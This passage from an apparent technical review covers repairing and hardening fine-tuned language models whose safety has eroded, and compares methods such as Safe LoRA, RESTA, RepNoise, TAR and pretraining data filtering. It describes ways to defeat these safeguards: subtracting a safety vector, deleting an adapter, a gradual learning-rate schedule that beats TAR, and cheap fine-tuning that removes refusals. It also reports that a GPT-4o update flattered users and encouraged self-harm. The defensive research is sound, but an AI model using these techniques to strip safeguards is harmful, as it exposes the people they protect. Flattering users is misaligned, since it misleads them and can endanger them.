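A strength that worked elsewhere, such as the 0.5 that Bhardwaj and colleagues used for every task, may not work for a provider's own model. The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the safety vector, which varies with the training used to produce it, and on how much safety the model has lost.

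This failure, unlike a backdoor, shows up in ordinary tests, and the provider can go back to the unrepaired weights and try again. A smaller loss of medical accuracy would be harder to notice without a test of the customer's task, which the provider may not have.

### Safety rules that general tests miss

A different problem appeared when Seth and colleagues repaired their credit-risk assistant, which had stopped refusing prompts that invited unlawful discrimination. Repair and then steering had the following effects:

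| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Answers citing sex, religion or similar traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| After repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

The repair looks perfect in the first column, but it recovered only half of the lost refusals on the fair-lending prompts. Steering recovered the rest. These counts are tiny, though. All the percentages in the last two columns fit a set of 24 prompts, in which case the original model refused two, the repaired model one and the steered model two.

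The last column is more worrying because 83.3% of the answers still contained a discriminatory justification after both steps, compared with 66.7% for the original model. The repair did not make the assistant less useful, since its decision quality score rose from 0.524 to 0.616. Steering was harder to get right. Seth and colleagues had traced the damage mainly to the later layers, but strong steering there made the assistant much worse at its job, so they steered gently in the early layers instead.

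The original chat model was already poor at fair lending, so copying its behavior could not have made the assistant acceptable. A safety vector made from general judgments about harmful answers may also contain little about lending law. The customer is likely to know these rules better than the provider, and could supply test prompts and examples of correct answers for both the repair and the release test.

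### Does safety have its own directions in the weights?

Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and the in-training defense SaLoRA all depend on the idea that safety occupies its own directions in the weights.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, or of a copy trained only for safety, and ranked the directions of the difference by size. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each update lay along the largest directions.

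About the same share of both kinds of update lay along these directions, though the shares should have differed if the directions were specific to safety. The share was also no larger than for random directions. The largest directions affected the model's behavior more, but this was true for both math ability and harmfulness.

Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then projected the update to keep only some of its directions. For Qwen-2.5-3B, fine-tuning raised math accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping half of the directions lowered accuracy to 65% and the rating to 1.69. The projection removed 58% of the added harmfulness and 67% of the added accuracy. Safe LoRA normally projects only some layers, but they also tested individual layers and found none that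 separated safety from learning.

A third test compared the main directions of different updates. In the ordinary aligned models, the harmful updates overlapped most with the math updates, not with the change from safety training. The main directions of the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests also overlapped.

This evidence is strongest against methods that decide what to keep by direction alone. It is weaker against RESTA and task arithmetic, because the overlap measure ignores sign. The measure treats the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) as overlapping completely because they lie on the same line, but if adding one restores safety, adding the other removes it. RESTA and task arithmetic only need a step along the safety vector to help safety more than it hurts the user's task. One-shot FT trains on a refusal and doesn't use safety directions.

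The result for hidden states doesn't rule out SLDR or Q-realign either, because two groups of states can vary along the same main directions and still lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Q-realign's classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests more than 90% of the time.

*AsFT* (2025) defends the idea of safety directions. It reports that harmful updates are mostly at right angles to the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, more so than random updates are. This finding supports discarding the part of an update that lies outside the safety direction, as Safe LoRA does. But discarding that part helps an honest customer only if useful learning lies inside the safety direction, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference between useful and harmful updates. The finding also fits poorly with RESTA's explanation that fine-tuning moves the model backward along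 the safety vector.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests that the method of safety training matters. The similarity between the main directions of the safety training and those of the model's existing weights was typically below 0.1 with LoRA, and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. A provider might therefore do better with a safety vector made with LoRA. But the paper's comparison was with weights the model already had, so it doesn't show that adding the vector would preserve what the model learned from a customer's data.

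A repair can also work when the explanation for it is wrong. In the medical case, SafeMERGE raised refusals without reducing accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues used math as their only useful task, so the trade-off may differ on other tasks. Their results justify measuring task accuracy after every repair, but not abandoning repair by arithmetic.

### What the provider knows, and what happens next time

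Akram and colleagues object on more practical grounds that a provider rarely knows which model or which examples were compromised. After detecting a loss of safety, the provider may not know how the model changed or whether someone will fine-tune it again. They conclude that hardening is preferable, although they only compared hardening methods with each other and didn't test a repair.

The provider can test or repair every model, so not knowing which ones were compromised is a minor problem. Most repairs also don't require knowing which examples caused the damage, because they work from reference weights or general safety data. Patcher, one of the repairs Akram and colleagues criticize, also works without the training data, but it needs a reported failure, so their objection is partly right about Patcher.

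The provider of a fine-tuning service also knows exactly how the weights changed, since it can subtract the aligned model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. But it may not know how that change affects the model's behavior. A safety test measures this reasonably well for an ordinary loss of refusals but not for a backdoor, so the objection holds for backdoors.

The strongest objection concerns further fine-tuning. A repair corrects the current weights and isn't meant to protect them against the next training run. Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs stay effective over repeated rounds. To be safe, the provider has to retest the model after each round and repair it if necessary.

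Errors from repeated repairs can also accumulate. Suppose each round of fine-tuning removes 0.08 of the safety vector, as in the two-weight example, and the provider adds back 0.5 each time. After five rounds, the model has moved 5 × 0.42 = 2.1 safety vectors too far. In the medical case, one full vector was enough to ruin the model. The provider can avoid this by choosing the repair strength separately for each round, or by saving the unrepaired weights, continuing training from them, and repairing only the result.

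Further rounds of fine-tuning are a problem for hardening too. Vaccine and Booster both lost much of their effect in longer training runs, and a second job would start from a model whose protection the first had already weakened. An in-training defense runs again with each job, so it doesn't depend on protection left over from earlier jobs.

### When prevention is the better choice

A provider that suspects an attack should try to keep the backdoor out, because it can't confirm afterward that a repair has removed it. It can reject the data or use an in-training defense. Adaptive regularization and Safety Bottleneck Regularization each lowered a backdoor's success rate to below 5% in their developers' tests. There is less reason to rely on hardening here, since it failed completely against EmbedX.

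Prevention also makes sense when a customer fine-tunes the same model often and deploys each version immediately. Repair would require a new safety test for each version, and a missed problem would reach users before anyone could correct it. The provider still has to test models trained with a defense, but it is less likely to need to hold one back for repair.

If the customer's work has its own safety rules, including examples of them in the training data is better than relying on a general repair to restore them. Training on safety examples is also better than repair when the customer can't provide a good test of the task, because the provider can't tell whether a repair has damaged the model's performance on it. If earlier jobs of the same kind caused large losses of safety, a defended training run may be a better starting point than weight arithmetic, which did worse on badly damaged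 models.

Prevention is better than repair when the provider won't control the model after training. *LoX* (2025) points out that attackers have no incentive to undo damage they wanted.

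## Why does repair not protect a model whose weights users hold?

A repair protects people only if someone runs it and nobody undoes it. A fine-tuning provider can ensure both as long as it keeps the weights. Users who hold the weights can skip the repair or undo it.

### Who runs the repair, and who can undo it

Repair comes after fine-tuning, so only someone who has the fine-tuned weights can do it. When a user downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it at home, only the user has those weights. A user who trained the model to stop refusing has no reason to restore its refusals.

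If a provider repairs a model and then hands over the weights, a user who saved a copy before the repair can go back to it. Other users may be able to reverse the arithmetic. RESTA adds a multiple of a safety vector to the weights, so subtracting the same multiple restores the unrepaired model, and a user could estimate that vector from published base and chat models. Safe LoRA is harder to reverse because it discards part of the user's update. But the user can always fine-tune the model again, and ten examples can be enough to remove its refusals.

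A repaired model probably resists further fine-tuning no better than the aligned model did. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra safety training makes a model more resistant. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to refuse 10,000 unsafe questions and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples. Its average harmfulness, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.75. Without the extra refusal training, it rose only to 0.47. After 10,000 harmful examples, the score was 0.76 with the extra training and 0.74 without it. The extra training added no resistance, and repair by retraining uses the same kind of example.

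Output filters have the same weakness. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recommend releasing filters alongside open models but note that anyone with the weights can easily turn them off. SLDR has this weakness too, because it repairs the model by switching on an extra adapter when a request looks harmful. A user who deletes the adapter gets the damaged model back.

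A provider that hosts a model can still change or withdraw it after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing the model, existing copies would still work.

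Many people want models without refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Three ways to divide control

How much a repair achieves depends on where the training happens and where the weights go afterward:

| Arrangement | Can the provider require repair? | Can the user undo it? | Whom does it protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
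| The weights never leave the provider | Yes | Only through another fine-tuning job, which the provider can test and repair again | Honest customers, the people who use their models, and potential victims of an attacker |
| The provider trains the model, then hands over the weights | Yes, before the download | Yes | Honest customers and the people who use their models |
| The user trains the model at home | No | Yes | Users who choose to run it, and the people who use their models |

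When the provider keeps the weights, it decides which weights to use for each request. An attacker can upload more harmful data but can't make the provider serve the unrepaired model. This protection still depends on how well the repair works, and the repair may leave a backdoor in place. The protection also ends if someone steals the weights.

Crusoe and Tinker let customers download the weights of the models they have trained. Repairing every model before export would help customers who never test for safety, because they would get the safer version by default. But it would hardly hinder an attacker, who could remove the repair with another short training run. Because these services train open-weight models, the attacker could also download the original and train it elsewhere.

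A provider can give users only part of a model by keeping some layers on its servers, so that users can't run the model alone. Casper and colleagues treat this split deployment as a possible step before a full release, but they warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, at least in small models. Nobody knows how much of a large model the provider would have to hide. The user's computer and the server also have to exchange data for every word the model generates, which slows the output.

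When users fine-tune the weights themselves, the developer can publish repair tools and instructions but can't make anyone use them. Any protection that must work without the user's cooperation has to be in the weights when the developer releases them.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some hardening methods, such as RepNoise and TAR, were attempts to protect models from people who hold the weights. Vaccine and Booster came from research on fine-tuning services, but the developer applies them before any user data arrives, so they can also be used on a model that will be released.

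RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The second is small when the model's internal signals for harmful text look like random noise. The third is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means training increases this loss. Rosati and colleagues wanted to remove the information an attacker would build on, not just train the model to refuse. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness score of 0.12 or 0.13 with RepNoise and 0.72 to 0.74 without it.

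TAR instead rehearses the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first suppress some dangerous knowledge and then solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\,L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\,\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still maximally uncertain about the dangerous topic, and L_retain preserves the model's other abilities. Booster also simulates harmful training, but only for one step.

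Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model correctly answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing would give 25%. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. With the best of the other methods, accuracy returned to 61.3% after the attacks. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss that few developers would accept.

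TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which repair usually restores. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also reduced a conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The original RepNoise code had presented the harmful examples in a fixed order. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the original scores fell within the range of the new results. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst run made the model almost as harmful as one with no defense.

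TAR also failed in some runs. For each of three attacks from the original paper, the attacker's best of five runs brought biosecurity accuracy above 60%. The average over many attacks is a poor measure of protection because an attacker can try several times and keep the most harmful model. If one run in five succeeded, an attacker who tried five times would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

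Qi, Wei and colleagues also found why TAR stopped some attacks. The first training steps produced enormous gradients, which changed the weights too much for the attack to work. An attacker could avoid this by starting with very small updates, increasing their size gradually over 100 training steps instead of 30, and then reducing it again. With this schedule, the attack succeeded reliably. Such schedules are common in ordinary training, so an attacker could use one without knowing about TAR.

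The dangerous knowledge was also still in the model. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored biosecurity accuracy, and 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. An honest user could therefore lose the protection by accident. These examples were not typical customer data, though, because one set trained the model to adopt an obedient new identity and researchers had selected the other for its tendency to weaken safety.

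The paper on TAR originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but its revised version claims hundreds. Similarly, Casper and colleagues' survey says that developers of these defenses often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, but the best defenses hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack the models.

*TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, also finds that current hardening methods largely fail. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tried the simplest change to an attack, which is to train for longer. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release.

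That alone is a low bar, because the smallest increase was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average increase was 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores of 0.515 to 0.527 and the undefended model with 0.528, so the defenses made almost no difference there.

One combination did hold, with a method called VAA keeping the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B at 0.069 or less throughout. But VAA had already lowered the model's average accuracy on general tests from 66.4% to 42.5%, so an attacker would have gained little from the model anyway. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and don't know whether VAA would withstand a longer one.

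They also point out that some defenses only partly work once users hold the weights. Antibody, for example, hardens the model but also relies on the provider to weight the examples during the user's training. A user who downloaded the hardened model and trained it independently would lose that part of the protection.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A more durable approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

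The filtered models remained substantially resistant to attacks of up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of biology text, more than ten times as long as defenses applied after pretraining had held. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. An honest user who has never heard of repair would therefore keep the filtering's protection after fine-tuning.

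Filtering has two limits. First, the model can still use dangerous information that a user puts into the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Second, filtering acts on a model's knowledge rather than its tendency to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but that it is less durable against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A filtered model can lose its refusals during fine-tuning, so it may still need repair.

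Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models can disappear or reverse when the weights are rewritten without changing the outputs. Such a rewrite doesn't restore the missing information, so some of the measured resistance may come from how easily the attack can adjust a particular set of weights. The result comes from a short attack, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless against longer ones.

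In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This removes as much of the unwanted ability and harms the model's other abilities less. They also found that filtering works better on larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the training text and add active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The table shows how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as a model trained without a filter.

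| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the required training by about 20 for the largest model, while unlearning afterward multiplied it by only 1.5. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

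### How much does the attacker have to pay?

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can only try to make this hard enough that fewer people do it.

So far, the computing needed to restore a lost ability has cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. For a model with 3 billion weights, restoring the lost ability took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

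The 20-fold increase from suppression looks less impressive in these terms. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so 2.09 million tokens on a model with 1.03 billion weights require

$$6 \times (1.03 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.09 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100, that is about 40 seconds of computing, compared with 2 seconds for filtering alone.

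Recovery does take more computing in larger models. The protein model with 650 million weights needed about a quarter as much as the one with 3 billion, and the two smallest recovered before the first measurement. If suppression also continues to improve with size, it could become a real obstacle in models with hundreds of billions of weights, but nobody has tested this.

Data and skill may be harder to get than computing time. An attacker who wants to restore knowledge of biological weapons needs good text on the subject and has to know how to train a model. Removing refusals takes much less data and skill. Once one person uploads a model without its safeguards, everyone else can download it, so difficulties that would deter most individuals may not do much to limit the spread of such models.

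### Users who want the repair

Most of this matters only for users who want an unsafe model. A developer who fine-tunes an open model on medical or legal text usually doesn't want it to help with crimes. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is typically best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage is in their copy, not in the one the original developer released.

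Such a developer has nearly everything a provider would need to repair the model, and can even repeat the training with an in-training defense. The main difficulty is noticing the problem, because testing only task accuracy won't reveal it.

Repair is also useful to companies that deploy models from strangers. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend extra safety training before deploying an untrusted third-party model. They compared six fine-tuning methods on four models, both for removing safety behavior and for restoring it. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) was the most effective at removing it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, restored it best but made the models less useful. Traces of earlier rounds remained after several rounds of removal and restoration, so a company can't assume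 that one repair returns a model to its original state.

A company in this position often knows little about the model's history. To use a safety vector, it has to know which aligned model the stranger started from. Researchers have developed ways to infer the original model from the weights alone, and Casper and colleagues list them among the tools for tracking open models. Even if the company finds the right original, the stranger may have planted a backdoor that the repair doesn't remove, so the company should also filter requests and answers once the model is in use.

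Anyone who runs an open model for others can still impose repair on them, because whoever runs the model controls the weights those users rely on. If a bank downloads an open model, repairs it and offers it through a chat window, its customers can't undo the repair. The bank is in the same position as the provider of a fine-tuning service that never releases its weights.

Companies that host other people's models could make repair a condition of service. They hold a copy of the weights, so they can test the model, repair it if the owner agrees, and refuse to run it if the owner doesn't. An owner who objects can switch hosts or buy hardware to run the model, but many small developers would probably accept a repair that didn't reduce their model's task accuracy.

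A website that only distributes model files could test uploads and reject the unsafe ones, but it can't control what people do with a file after downloading it. Even the testing is hard. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, because there are so many models, their designs differ and new ones keep arriving.
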